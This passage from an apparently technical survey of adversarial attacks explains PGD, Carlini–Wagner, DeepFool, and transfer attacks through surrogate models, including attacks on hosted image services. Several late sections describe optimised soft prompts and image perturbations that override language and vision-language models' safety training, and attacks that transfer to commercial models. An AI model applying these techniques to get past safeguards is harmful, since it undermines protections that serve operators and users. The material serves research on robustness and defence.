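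Mądry and colleagues conceded that isolated higher maxima might exist, but argued that first-order methods would struggle to find them. That is reasonable if the attacker starts at random, but an attacker can also start from a perturbation computed on another model. Against one defence on the RobustBench leaderboard, examples made on a related model succeeded where the standard attacks had not.

Similar losses also do not guarantee similar answers. A slightly higher loss can be enough to change the label, so restarts can lower accuracy even when they barely raise the loss. The MNIST results of Mądry and colleagues, at a budget of 0.3, suggest that this happened:

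| Steps | Accuracy with one start | Accuracy with 20 starts |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 93.2% | 90.4% |
| 100 | 91.8% | 89.3% |

The error rate rose from 6.8% under the weakest of these attacks to 10.7% under the strongest. Restarts may help partly because a single run cannot move a pixel across the whole box. With steps of 0.01, a 40-step attack can move a pixel by at most 0.4, but the box is 0.6 wide. If a pixel starts near the wrong edge, the attack may be unable to move it to the opposite one.

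PGD also needs informative gradients. When Mądry and colleagues inspected their robust MNIST network, they found that its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with one non-zero weight. These filters pass on only the part of a pixel's value above a threshold, so dark pixels become zero. This protects against small changes to black pixels. But the output is flat below the threshold, so the gradient there is zero even when a larger change to the pixel would have an effect.

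This matters little for the ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, which rules out such changes, but an ℓ2 budget allows large changes to a few pixels. Mądry and colleagues reported good accuracy on this network under ℓ2 perturbations as large as 4.5. They also used PGD for that measurement, so it is less reliable than their ℓ∞ results.

The conjecture is most useful as a minimum standard, since a defence that fails against PGD is not robust. Whether a defence that withstands PGD is robust depends on the network and on the loss that PGD maximises.

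### Cross-entropy and the margin

The experiment with 100,000 starts used cross-entropy throughout. Cross-entropy is high when the true class has a low probability, but a classifier makes a mistake only when another class has a higher one. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, constructed a case in which the two goals conflict. With ten classes, an attacker might have to choose between these two perturbations:

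| Perturbation | True class | Highest other class | Cross-entropy | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.11 | 0.10 | 2.21 | Correct |
| B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.71 | Wrong |

An attack that maximised cross-entropy perfectly would choose A and miss the adversarial example.

A margin loss compares the classes directly. If zⱼ is the logit of class j, the margin is

max over j ≠ y of (zⱼ − z_y)

The margin is positive exactly when the answer is wrong. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so the margin is about −0.10 for A and +0.04 for B. Robey and colleagues prove that if the box contains an adversarial example, the perturbation with the largest margin produces one. The proof applies to the exact maximum, but gradient steps on the margin can also stop at a local maximum.

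They therefore ran a separate margin attack for each wrong class and kept the best result, which matched AutoAttack on leading CIFAR-10 defences. This takes nine attacks per image on CIFAR-10 but would take 999 on ImageNet. They also argue that the defender should keep cross-entropy, because it is an upper bound on the error (up to a constant factor) and training lowers that bound. The attacker wants to raise the error, and raising an upper bound does not guarantee that.

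In practice the difference between the margin loss and cross-entropy may be small. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD with both, labelling the margin version CW in their tables, and cross-entropy was slightly more effective against both their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. With 40 steps and one start, accuracy on MNIST was 94.0% under the margin loss and 93.2% under cross-entropy. On CIFAR-10 it was 46.8% with 30 steps of the margin attack and 45.8% with 20 steps of the cross-entropy attack.

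*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) repeats the stronger claim that maximising cross-entropy produces weak adversaries and ineffective training. There is little evidence that the training is ineffective, since the margin-based training of Robey and colleagues produced networks only about as robust as those trained with the standard method. Its clearer advantage was that robustness on test images did not decline late in training, as it often does with standard adversarial training.

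Cross-entropy can make PGD fail because its gradient can become too small to represent. The loss's derivative with respect to a wrong class's logit is that class's probability, and its derivative with respect to the true logit is the true class's probability minus one. Both are close to zero when the network is confident and correct. In a two-class network whose true logit leads by 5, each has a magnitude of about 0.007. Multiplying all the logits by 100 changes neither the network's answers nor its adversarial examples, but it increases the lead to 500 and reduces the wrong class's probability to about 10⁻²¹⁷. In 32-bit arithmetic this rounds to zero, so the gradient is zero and PGD does not move.

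PGD uses only the signs of the gradients, so very small gradients are harmless unless they are exactly zero. The margin avoids this problem because its derivatives with respect to the two leading logits are always +1 and −1. Defensive distillation makes logits very large, and the resulting zero gradients made it look strong until Carlini and Wagner broke it.

### The Carlini and Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner did not fix a budget. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they looked for the smallest change that would make the network answer with a chosen class t. In its ℓ2 form, their attack solves

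minimise: ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ, −κ )

where Z gives the logits. With κ = 0, f is positive until class t has the highest logit and then stays at zero, so the attack has no reason to push further. A larger κ makes the attack continue until t leads by κ, which produces an example that the network misclassifies with more confidence.

The weight c sets how much the target class matters relative to distance. If it is too small, the attack leaves the image almost unchanged, and if it is too large, the change is bigger than necessary. Carlini and Wagner used binary search to find the smallest c for which the attack succeeded. In their comparison of losses, they tried 20 values of c per image, with 10,000 gradient steps for each.

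They also had to keep every pixel between 0 and 1. Clipping after each step, as PGD does, can interfere with optimisers that carry information from one step to the next, because the clip moves the image without updating that information. They therefore wrote each pixel of the altered image as

xᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(wᵢ) + 1)

and optimised w instead of δ. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, every value of w gives a valid pixel. They used the Adam optimiser, which reached results of the same quality as plain gradient descent in far fewer steps.

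Carlini and Wagner tested seven versions of f on MNIST. Three of them show how much the choice matters:

| Loss | Random target: success | Mean ℓ2 change | Hardest target: success | Mean ℓ2 change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 100% | 4.35 | 100% | 7.76 |
| Difference between probabilities | 44% | 3.22 | 18% | 2.93 |
| Difference between logits | 100% | 3.47 | 100% | 6.03 |

The means include only successful attacks, so the low values for the probability loss come from the easier images. Attacks using cross-entropy always reached the target but needed changes about a quarter larger than those using the logit loss.

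Losses based on probabilities fail because the target's probability starts near zero and barely changes when the image changes slightly. The attack therefore needs an enormous c to make any progress, averaging 10⁶ for a loss that used only the target's probability. Once the image starts to change, the probability responds much more strongly, and with such a large c, distance has almost no effect on the attack. Logits change roughly linearly along the path from an image to its adversarial version, so one value of c can work throughout.

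The change of variables mattered much less. With the logit loss and random targets, clipping after each step gave a mean of 3.41, slightly better than the 3.47 in the table.

The method needs changes for the ℓ∞ norm, which depends only on the largest entry of δ. Gradient descent would lower that entry while another grew to take its place, and could alternate between the two indefinitely. Carlini and Wagner instead penalised every entry above a threshold τ and lowered τ by 10% whenever all the entries fell below it.

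This gained little over I-FGSM on CIFAR-10. With random targets, the mean change was 0.013, compared with 0.014 for I-FGSM. With the easiest target for each image, I-FGSM did better (0.0078 against 0.0092), despite the paper's claim that its attacks always found closer examples. The advantage was clearer on ImageNet, where I-FGSM needed changes three times as large when the target was the least likely class.

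### Fixed budgets and smallest perturbations

*DeepFool* looks for the smallest perturbation in a more geometric way. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) began with a linear classifier that has two classes and a score f(x) = w·x + b, whose sign gives the answer. The shortest way to the boundary is straight towards it, and the perturbation is

r = −f(x) · w / ‖w‖₂²

with length |f(x)|/‖w‖₂. For a network with many classes, the attack replaces each class's score with its straight-line approximation at the current image. It then computes the distance to the boundary with every other class, moves to the nearest boundary, and repeats until the answer changes. The result often lies exactly on the boundary, so the attack makes the total perturbation 2% longer.

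The class with the nearest decision boundary may not be the one with the second-highest score. If class A trails the predicted class by 2 and the gap closes at a rate of 4 per unit of distance, its boundary is 0.5 away. If class B trails by 1 and the gap closes at a rate of 1, its boundary is 1 away. *DeepFool* would move towards A, while an attack using a margin loss that targets the highest wrong logit would first move towards B.

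The attack usually needed fewer than three rounds. On one CIFAR-10 network, it took 1.1 seconds per image and found perturbations averaging 2.3% of the image's ℓ2 length. The L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues took more than 50 seconds to find perturbations of nearly the same size, 2.4%. FGSM took 0.18 seconds, but its perturbations averaged 12%. Part of that gap arose because FGSM used one ε for all images, large enough to fool the network on 90% of them, and most of those images needed a smaller one.

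Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues noted that their method, *DeepFool*, does not guarantee the smallest perturbation, and Carlini and Wagner later found much smaller ones. On ImageNet images that Inception v3 classified correctly, the mean ℓ2 distance was 0.91 with *DeepFool* and 0.32 with Carlini and Wagner's attack. Measuring this network's robustness with *DeepFool* would therefore have overestimated it almost threefold. However, Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack took 10 to 100 times as long as earlier ones.

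The two ways of posing the attacker's problem are closely related. If d(x) is the distance from a correctly classified image to its nearest adversarial example, robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of all test images that the network classifies correctly and that have d(x) > ε. A search for the smallest perturbation therefore estimates robust accuracy at every budget. An attacker can also use PGD to find the smallest perturbation by running it at different budgets, which is how Carlini and Wagner measured distances for I-FGSM.

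The *DeepFool* and Carlini–Wagner papers mainly report the average distance to the nearest adversarial example, but this average can hide important differences between networks. If one network has distances of 0.1 and 1.9 for two images, and another has a distance of 1.0 for both, each network's average is 1.0. At a budget of 0.5, however, the first network has 50% robust accuracy on these images and the second has 100%.

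PGD is usually the more direct test of a claim about one budget. It can use the whole budget on every image, and it has no weight c to tune. The user must still choose the step size and the number of steps, and poor choices can make a defence look strong. Later attacks try to prevent this by setting the step size automatically. Searching for the smallest perturbation makes more sense when nobody has agreed on a budget, or when a network might fail just beyond the claimed budget.

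A weak attack can lead to the wrong conclusion about whether a defence helps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network for a few more epochs on FGSM examples and measured its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool. After the first epoch, the DeepFool measurements showed that the network had become less robust. The FGSM measurements missed this decline and later exaggerated the effect of the training.

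## Why adversarial examples transfer between models

PGD, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack all need gradients, so an attacker without access to the target model has to run them on a surrogate. The resulting adversarial examples often fool the target too, sometimes when the two are completely different kinds of model. Researchers have proposed several explanations for this.

### Attacking through a surrogate

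In the simplest version, the attacker trains a surrogate on data like the target's, runs FGSM or PGD on it, and submits the altered images to the target. This takes a large labelled training set, which an outsider may not have. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, got around the problem by making up most of the training images and letting the target label them:

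1. Collect a few plausible inputs, such as ten images of each digit.
2. Choose a network architecture that suits the task.
3. Send every image to the target and record the label it returns.
4. Train the surrogate on these images and labels.
5. For each image x with label l, add a new image x + λ · sign(∇ₓF_l(x)), where F_l is the surrogate's output for class l and λ is a step size.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 several times, then attack the surrogate.

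Step 5 doubles the collection, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. The new images lie in directions where the surrogate's output changes quickly, which is where the target's labels are most informative about its decision boundary. When Papernot and colleagues queried the target with random noise instead, the surrogates did not learn.

Their first target was a digit classifier with 94.97% clean accuracy, hosted by MetaMind, a company that trained networks automatically on data its customers uploaded. One surrogate started from 150 MNIST test digits, and another from 100 digits the researchers drew on a laptop trackpad. The first surrogate classified 81.20% of MNIST test digits correctly, and the MetaMind model misclassified 84.24% of the FGSM examples made on it. The second classified only 67% correctly, yet the MetaMind model still misclassified 78.72% of its FGSM examples. A surrogate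 can therefore be much less accurate than its target and still be useful to an attacker.

They then attacked models hosted by Amazon and Google, using either a neural network or logistic regression as the surrogate. The last two columns give the share of altered digits that each hosted model misclassified:

| Queries | Surrogate | Amazon | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | Neural network | 87.44% | 84.50% |
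| 800 | Logistic regression | 96.19% | 88.94% |
| 6,400 | Neural network | 96.78% | 97.17% |
| 6,400 | Logistic regression | 96.43% | 92.05% |

These numbers are less alarming than they look, because all the attacks used ε = 0.3, about 77 of 255 brightness steps, and both hosted models already misclassified about 8% of unaltered digits. The researchers had also trained the targets themselves, by uploading MNIST to each service. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) points out that the Google product in this test trained models on the customer's own data, whereas Google's Cloud Vision service uses a model trained on large amounts of Google's data. The 2016 results show that an attacker can copy a simple digit classifier well enough to fool it, but they provide little evidence about attacks on a company's own image-recognition product.

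Papernot and colleagues also concluded that the surrogate's architecture has a limited effect on transfer. Their measurements support this only for large perturbations. At ε = 0.4, transfer from nine architectures to a locally trained network ranged from 43% to 76%, and the best surrogate had the same architecture as the target. With larger perturbations, the other eight reached between 72% and 80%.

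The surrogate can be a different type of model from the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports that neural networks and logistic regression both worked as surrogates for support vector machines, decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers. Decision trees have no useful gradients, so an attacker can use the surrogate's gradients instead.

### Any wrong answer or a chosen one

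Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, tested transfer on ImageNet rather than digits, with five networks: three ResNets of different depths, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. They used 100 images that all five classified correctly, so none of the errors they counted existed before the attack. They made examples on one network, or on four at once, and tried them on a network they had left out:

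| Attacker's goal | Made on | Success on another network | Typical change per pixel value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any wrong answer | One network | 61–95% | 23 of 255 |
| Any wrong answer | Four networks | 94–100% | 17 of 255 |
| A chosen answer | One network | 0–4% | 23 of 255 |
| A chosen answer | Four networks | 11–46% | 30 of 255 |

The last column is the root mean square of the changes. An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 caps this value at 8, so these perturbations are large by current standards. Liu and colleagues also made examples with a value below 2, which fooled the network they were made on but transferred poorly.

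Targeted examples made with a single surrogate almost never kept their chosen label on other networks. To see why, Liu and colleagues altered a photograph of an anemone fish along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction at right angles to it. Every network gave the correct label in a region around the original photograph, and the edges of these regions nearly coincided. Further out, the networks gave different wrong labels.

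An untargeted attack only has to leave the region of the true class, which is in roughly the same place for all five networks. A targeted attack has to reach the region of one particular wrong class, which may be elsewhere on another network or missing from the plane, since each network produced at most 21 of the 1,000 possible labels there. Attacking four networks at once helps because the image must land where all four networks' regions for the target class overlap, and it is then more likely to fall within a fifth network's region too.

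Unlike the other networks, VGG-16 also had a small hole inside its correct region where it gave wrong answers. An attack on VGG-16 that stopped in this hole would need only a small perturbation, but the resulting adversarial example would not transfer to the other networks. These plots show only one image and one plane, so they illustrate the explanation but are weak evidence for it.

### Aligned gradients

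Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a condition for transfer from the same straight-line approximation that underlies FGSM. Let g be the gradient of the target's loss at an image and ĝ the gradient of the surrogate's loss. Under an ℓ2 budget, the best perturbation against the surrogate is δ = εĝ/‖ĝ‖₂. It raises the target's loss by about

δ · g = ε (ĝ · g)/‖ĝ‖₂ = ε ‖g‖₂ cos θ

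where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with full access would have θ = 0 and gain ε‖g‖₂, so cos θ is the share of the white-box effect that survives transfer. If ε = 0.5 and ‖g‖₂ = 4, the white-box attack raises the loss by 2. A surrogate whose gradient has a cosine of 0.25 with the target's raises it by 0.5.

The formula contains two influences on transfer, the size of the target's gradient and its alignment with the surrogate's. Demontis and colleagues added a third that the approximation leaves out: how much the surrogate's loss would change if the surrogate were retrained on a different sample of the same data. A complex surrogate can have a bumpy loss, with peaks that depend on the particular examples in its training set. An attack that climbs one of these peaks may fail on another model. A more strongly regularised surrogate has a smoother loss, and its peaks are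 more likely to appear in other models' losses too.

Demontis et al. (2019) tested how well attacks transfer on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces, with support vector machines, logistic regression, random forests and small neural networks. For the digits, only 8s and 9s, they trained the target and the surrogate (the model used to craft the attack) on separate sets of 5,900 images, and made a simple and a complex version of each type of model. Across the experiments, attacks transferred better when the surrogate's gradients were better aligned with the target's, and simpler versions usually made better surrogates. Simpler targets had smaller gradients and were harder to attack.

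The ImageNet evidence seems to contradict this. Liu and colleagues found that the cosines between the gradients of their five networks were close to zero, meaning the gradients were nearly at right angles, yet untargeted examples transferred well. The size of the perturbations may explain part of the discrepancy. On a 224-by-224-pixel colour image, a typical change of 23/255 amounts to an ℓ2 norm of about 35. Carlini and Wagner needed an average of only 0.32 to fool Inception v3 with full access. The networks differ, so the comparison is rough, but a perturbation a hundred times longer than necessary could lose 99% of its effect and still fool the network. Two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine of about 0.003, so even a cosine of 0.02 would be well above chance, though it would look like zero in a table.

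The straight-line approximation is also unreliable over such distances, and an iterative attack doesn't keep following the first gradient. The alignment formula is therefore most useful for small perturbations and smooth models.

The advice to use a simple surrogate has mixed support. In *Teach Me to Trick*, Pradhan, Shiwakoti and Bathuri (2025) trained a small ResNet-18 to imitate two larger CIFAR-10 networks, and 95% of the PGD examples made on it fooled a third network. Attacking the two larger networks together gave 96%, and attacking them separately gave 93% and 91%. The small surrogate was no handicap here, but pixel values typically changed by about 25 steps out of 255, which is large enough for every surrogate to do well.

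### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

FGSM finds one direction in which an image becomes adversarial. If there are many such directions, two models are more likely to share some. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted these directions by looking for perturbations at right angles to one another that each raise the loss enough to cause an error.

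Suppose that a step along the gradient raises the loss by five times the amount needed to fool the model. A step of the same length in another direction then succeeds if its cosine with the gradient is at least 1/5. The squared cosines of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most 25 such directions can succeed. Tramèr and colleagues prove that this maximum is achievable whenever the input has at least that many dimensions, and they show how to construct the directions.

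"The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples" reports experiments on MNIST with perturbations limited to an ℓ2 norm of 5. For a fully connected network, it found an average of 44.28 perpendicular adversarial directions, of which an average of 24.87 also fooled a second, deeper network. Random combinations of the directions, scaled to length 5, fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. Adversarial examples for these networks therefore fill broad regions that overlap.

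The result was much weaker for convolutional networks, which most image classifiers used at the time. The method found an average of 15.18 directions in these networks, of which 2.24 transferred. The paper's abstract gives only the figure of about 25. The counts also depend as much on the budget ε as on the network, because doubling ε halves the cosine required of each direction and allows up to four times as many directions. On MNIST, a length of 5 is equivalent to changing every pixel by about 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1.

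Tramèr and colleagues measured how far apart the decision boundaries of different models are. They moved from a test image towards an adversarial example, towards an image of another class, or in a random direction, and recorded where each model's answer changed. For most pairs of models, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to either one. In the adversarial direction, one neural network's boundary was on average 1.64 from the image, and a second network's boundary was 0.32 from the first. A perturbation of about 2 would typically cross both, and the attacks allowed perturbations of up to 5.

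*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) claims that transfer depends only on where the two models' boundaries lie relative to the adversarial example. For untargeted attacks this is true almost by definition, since an example transfers exactly when it is also on the wrong side of the target model's boundary. This leaves unexplained why the boundaries of separately trained models lie so close together.

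Adversarial examples don't always transfer between models. Tramèr and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions on the data, moving an image along the line between the average images of two classes fools any accurate linear classifier, and they found that it can fool more complex classifiers too. But they also built a variant of MNIST on which adversarial examples did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic classifier. Two models can therefore both be accurate and vulnerable without sharing adversarial examples. This suggests that transfer depends on the data and on which of its patterns each model learns.

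### Predictive but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* reports the argument that classifiers which rely on the same weak features will fail on the same perturbations. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) developed the best-known version in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that images contain patterns that really predict the class but that a small perturbation can reverse. People don't notice these patterns, but training only for accuracy doesn't discourage a network from using them, and two networks trained on similar data will tend to learn the same ones.

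In its main experiment, "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" (Ilyas et al., 2019) trained a network on images that seemed to be mislabelled. It added a perturbation to each CIFAR-10 training image so that an ordinary network would put the image in the next class on the list, then gave the image that class as its new label. A picture of class 3, for example, still looked like class 3 to a person but was labelled class 4. A new network trained only on these pictures classified about 44% of unaltered test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The visible content of the training pictures didn't match their labels, so the new network must have learned patterns from the perturbations that also occur in real photographs.

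The journal *Distill* published a set of replies the same year. Gabriel Goh examined another version of the experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues had chosen the new labels at random, and found that some of the trained network's accuracy could have come from robust features. The version with shifted labels did not have this problem. Preetum Nakkiran made adversarial examples that fooled one network but not others trained in the same way. A new network trained on relabelled copies of these examples learned nothing useful about real images.

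Nakkiran's result limits the theory without refuting it. Some adversarial examples exploit patterns in the data, and those are the ones that should transfer. Others exploit quirks of a single network, such as the hole in VGG-16's correct region. The theory also gives a reason for the nearby boundaries that Tramèr and colleagues measured, though the relabelling experiment doesn't show which features two given networks will share.

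### The same function with different representations

These explanations all concern changes to the input. An attacker with access to a network's internals can also change its representation, the list of numbers that an intermediate layer passes on. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues argue in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) that input attacks can transfer while representation attacks generally do not, and they prove this for a simple case.

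Suppose that a network turns an input x into a representation φ(x) with H numbers and computes its output as

f(x) = w · φ(x)

where w is a list of H weights. Build a second network by rotating the representation with an invertible matrix Q and adjusting the weights to compensate:

φ̃(x) = Q⁻¹φ(x), w̃ = Qᵀw

The rotation and the adjustment cancel, so w̃ · φ̃(x) = w · φ(x) for every input. Any change to the input therefore has the same effect on both networks, and input attacks transfer perfectly.

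Now add a perturbation δ to the representation instead. The first network's output changes by w · δ. The second network's output changes by w̃ · δ, which equals w · Qδ. With an ℓ2 budget of ε, the best attack on the first network is δ = εw/‖w‖₂, which changes its output by ε‖w‖₂. The share of this effect that reaches the second network is

R = (w · Qw)/‖w‖₂²

If Q is a random rotation or reflection, it keeps the length of w and turns w to a random direction. R is then the cosine of the angle between w and that direction, so it has the same distribution as one coordinate of a random point on the unit sphere in H dimensions. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the expected value of R is zero and its variance is the expected value of R². The squares of the H coordinates add up to 1 and, by symmetry, have equal expected values, so this variance is 1/H.

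For H = 4,096, a common size in language models, the standard deviation of R is 1/64. The effect on the second network averages about 1.2% of the intended size, and half the time it is in the wrong direction. By Gupta and colleagues' formula, the average size of the harm falls as 1/√H, although they write that it falls exponentially with H. The probability of a large ratio does fall exponentially. At H = 4,096, the chance that R exceeds 0.1 in either direction is below three in a billion.

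In one experiment, researchers used ten ResNet-18 classifiers trained on the same data (CIFAR-10) from different random starting weights. They took 20 images of one class and searched for a single perturbation that would make the networks classify all of them as a chosen second class. Perturbations of the pixels worked almost as well on networks that were not used in the search. Perturbations of an internal layer worked on the attacked networks but largely failed on the others, with some exceptions at the first layer, where the representations may not have diverged much.

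This was an easy case for input attacks. The attacker's chosen labels transferred here, but they almost never did between Liu and colleagues' ImageNet networks, which had different architectures and 1,000 classes. The ℓ∞ budgets of 0.25 to 1.0 were also very large if pixel values ran from 0 to 1.

In language models, the counterpart of an internal perturbation is a soft prompt, a series of adjustable vectors placed before the text that need not correspond to any words. Gupta and colleagues optimised soft prompts of 80 vectors to make one model comply with harmful requests, then tried them on other models with vectors of the same length. Most had no effect, though attackers have found text that works on several models. Soft prompts did transfer consistently among 13 versions of a Llama 3 model, which were the original and copies saved during further training on three datasets.

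Two measures of similarity help explain the difference. The average cosine between the models' representations of the same text was above 0.9 for the related versions and below 0.05 for independently developed models. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models arrange a set of inputs relative to one another, was above 0.99 for the related versions but also reached 0.99 for some unrelated pairs. The usual linear form of CKA ignores rotations, so two models can score highly on it even if their representations are rotated relative to each other, as in the proof.

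Gupta and colleagues also studied vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. In earlier work, image perturbations that overrode one such model's safety training had failed to transfer to others. They optimised a text suffix on two of 16 related models and tried it on the other 14. Success ranged from 0% to 100% and tended to be higher when the models shared a language model. They propose that image attacks fail to transfer because each vision-language model learns its own projector, the component that converts images into vectors for the language model. On this view, an image acts more like an internal perturbation than like an input. When they skipped the projector and optimised the vectors directly against the language model, the attacks did transfer.

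The proof's relevance depends on how closely real models resemble the two in it. The half about inputs is true of any two identical functions. Real classifiers agree on most ordinary images, but transfer depends on whether they agree on adversarial ones, and two models with the same accuracy can differ greatly on those. For instance, the examples that Wang and colleagues made on ResNet-50 rarely fooled a vision transformer. The proof assumes this agreement, which the theories of boundaries and features try to explain. Gupta and colleagues accept that real networks may differ by more than a random rotation.

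The half about representations is more informative, because it shows that internal attacks can fail even when two models behave identically. It is harder to apply to images, because an image is an input to the whole system. Two vision-language models that computed the same function would share all their image attacks, even if their projectors differed. Gupta and colleagues also cite work in which image perturbations did transfer between vision-language models. Most of those attacks had narrower goals, such as making a model misread one picture, while the failed ones had to override the model's instructions for any request. If the same kind of input transfers for one goal but not another, the projector cannot be the whole explanation.

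### Transfer to deployed systems

Liu and colleagues sent their ImageNet examples to Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, without knowing its model, training data or full list of labels. Of 100 targeted examples made on VGG-16, 57% received labels unrelated to the picture, and 2% received labels close to the chosen one. For examples made on four networks, the figures were 76% and 18%. The researchers judged by eye whether labels were related, because Clarifai's labels did not match ImageNet's. The examples therefore caused mislabelling fairly often even on an unknown system, though they needed the same large perturbations as before.

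In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) ran a much larger test on commercial cloud vision services. Simple surrogates did not necessarily do better, and no architecture was consistently best. The advice that Demontis and colleagues drew from small classifiers evidently does not apply to every real service.

Deployed systems also process the input before it reaches the network. A face-recognition system, for example, finds, crops and resizes the face. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) used the same recognition model, ArcFace, for the attack and the target, and changed only the program that detected and cropped the face. With one pair of detectors, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to 22%. Changing the resizing method made little difference. Optimising perturbations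 over several detectors and resizing methods at once improved transfer by up to 27%. They tested open-source components, not a commercial service, but the result shows that knowing the network exactly may not be enough. An input attack carries over as it does in Gupta and colleagues' proof only if the whole system, including the cropping step, computes the same function.

Recent attacks have nevertheless made commercial multimodal models give answers the attacker chose, which attacks built on a single network almost never did to other networks in 2016. Hu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Black-Box Vision-Language Models*, report that targeted image perturbations transferred to versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, report success rates above 90% against GPT-4.5,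 GPT-4o and o1. They count an attack as successful when the model's description of the altered picture is close enough to a description of the target picture, a looser test than matching one of ImageNet's 1,000 labels. OpenAI has since replaced all three models, so these rates may not hold for its current ones.

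## Why transferred examples often fail against defended models

Transferred examples can fool commercial systems, yet they often fail against classifiers that researchers have built to resist attack. Wang and colleagues ran about a hundred attacks under the same conditions to see which ones carry over. Most of the attacks used ResNet-50 as the surrogate and 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs, with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps of 1.6/255. The targets included undefended networks and five defences. The last two columns give success rates for I-FGSM and for OPS, a 2025 attack that averages gradients over many random transformations and small random shifts of the image:

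| Target | How it works | I-FGSM | OPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | The surrogate itself | 99.6% | 99.8% |
| VGG-16 | Undefended convolutional network | 36.5% | 98.8% |
| ViT | Undefended vision transformer | 7.5% | 90.6% |
| HGD | A trained denoiser cleans the image first | 5.9% | 98.1% |
| DiffPure | Adds noise, then removes it with an image-generating diffusion model | 8.7% | 88.9% |
| NRP | A trained purifier cleans the image first | 42.3% | 92.5% |
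| Randomised smoothing | Takes a vote over many noisy copies | 26.2% | 69.4% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on adversarial examples | 39.7% | 60.9% |

HGD and DiffPure both resist I-FGSM images well, but an undefended vision transformer resists them about as well, so a change of architecture can reduce transfer as much as a purifier does. NRP did worse than undefended VGG-16. HGD's apparent protection almost disappears when the attacker uses OPS, still with only ResNet-50 and the same budget, which shows that poor transfer is partly due to the attack.

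### Errors the model made anyway

The last row of the table is misleading because the benchmark's success rates include images that the target model misclassified before the attack. All but two of the roughly one hundred attacks scored between 38% and 51% on the adversarially trained model.

Wang and colleagues do not give the model's clean error on their 1,000 images, so the share of errors caused by each attack can only be estimated. The model comes from Wong and colleagues, whose two ImageNet networks had clean errors of 39.1% (trained at 2/255) and 44.55% (trained at 4/255) on a different set of images. Wang and colleagues also do not specify which of the two they used. If the clean error was 39.1% here too, I-FGSM's 39.7% would mean that the attack caused errors on 0.6% of the images. OPS would have caused errors on 21.8%, which is 36% of those the model had classified correctly.

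Targeted attacks support this reading, because a model that is wrong about a photograph will rarely pick the attacker's label out of 1,000. L2T, which learns which image transformations to use, made VGG-16 give the chosen label for 80.5% of images, but the adversarially trained model did so for only 0.2%. OPS scored 45.2% on the adversarially trained model, and every other targeted attack scored 0.3% or less. The OPS figure needs checking, because OPS reached only 19.7% on VGG-16 and the paper describes all the targeted attacks as having limited effect on defences.

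In *RobustBlack*, Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) avoid the problem by counting an attack as successful only if it changes the model's own answer. They ran 13 black-box attacks on ImageNet defences from the RobustBench leaderboard, at a budget of 4/255. One of the strongest, LGV, attacks several versions of a network saved during extra training. Its success rate fell from 87.39% on an undefended model to 2.17% on one that used adversarial training from 2020. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, LGV scores 44.6% on the adversarially trained model. The two papers use different models and budgets, but most of the gap between 2% and 45% probably comes from how they count successes.

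The clean error of randomised smoothing on the benchmark is also unknown, and the weakest attacks against it all score about 26%. The rates for HGD and DiffPure are easier to interpret because the lowest scores against them are so small that clean errors can account for only a few points.

### Overfitting to the surrogate

FGSM fooled ResNet-50 on 49.2% of the images, half as many as I-FGSM. On VGG-16, FGSM did better, with 54.6% against 36.5% for I-FGSM. Wang and colleagues conclude that I-FGSM overfits because its extra steps exploit details of ResNet-50's loss that other networks do not share.

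The momentum iterative method (MI-FGSM) tries to prevent this by following an accumulated gradient g, which starts at zero:

g ← μg + ∇ₓL(x + δ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(x + δ, y)‖₁

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g))

Here μ sets how much of the earlier gradients to keep. Dividing by the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute entries, gives every step's gradient the same total weight. Suppose one pixel's entry in the divided gradient alternates between +3 and −1, in some small unit. I-FGSM uses only the signs, so it moves the pixel up and down by 1.6 and leaves it where it started after ten steps. With μ = 1, the accumulated entry runs 3, 2, 5, 4, 7 and so on, never turning negative, so the pixel moves up at every step, by 16 in total.

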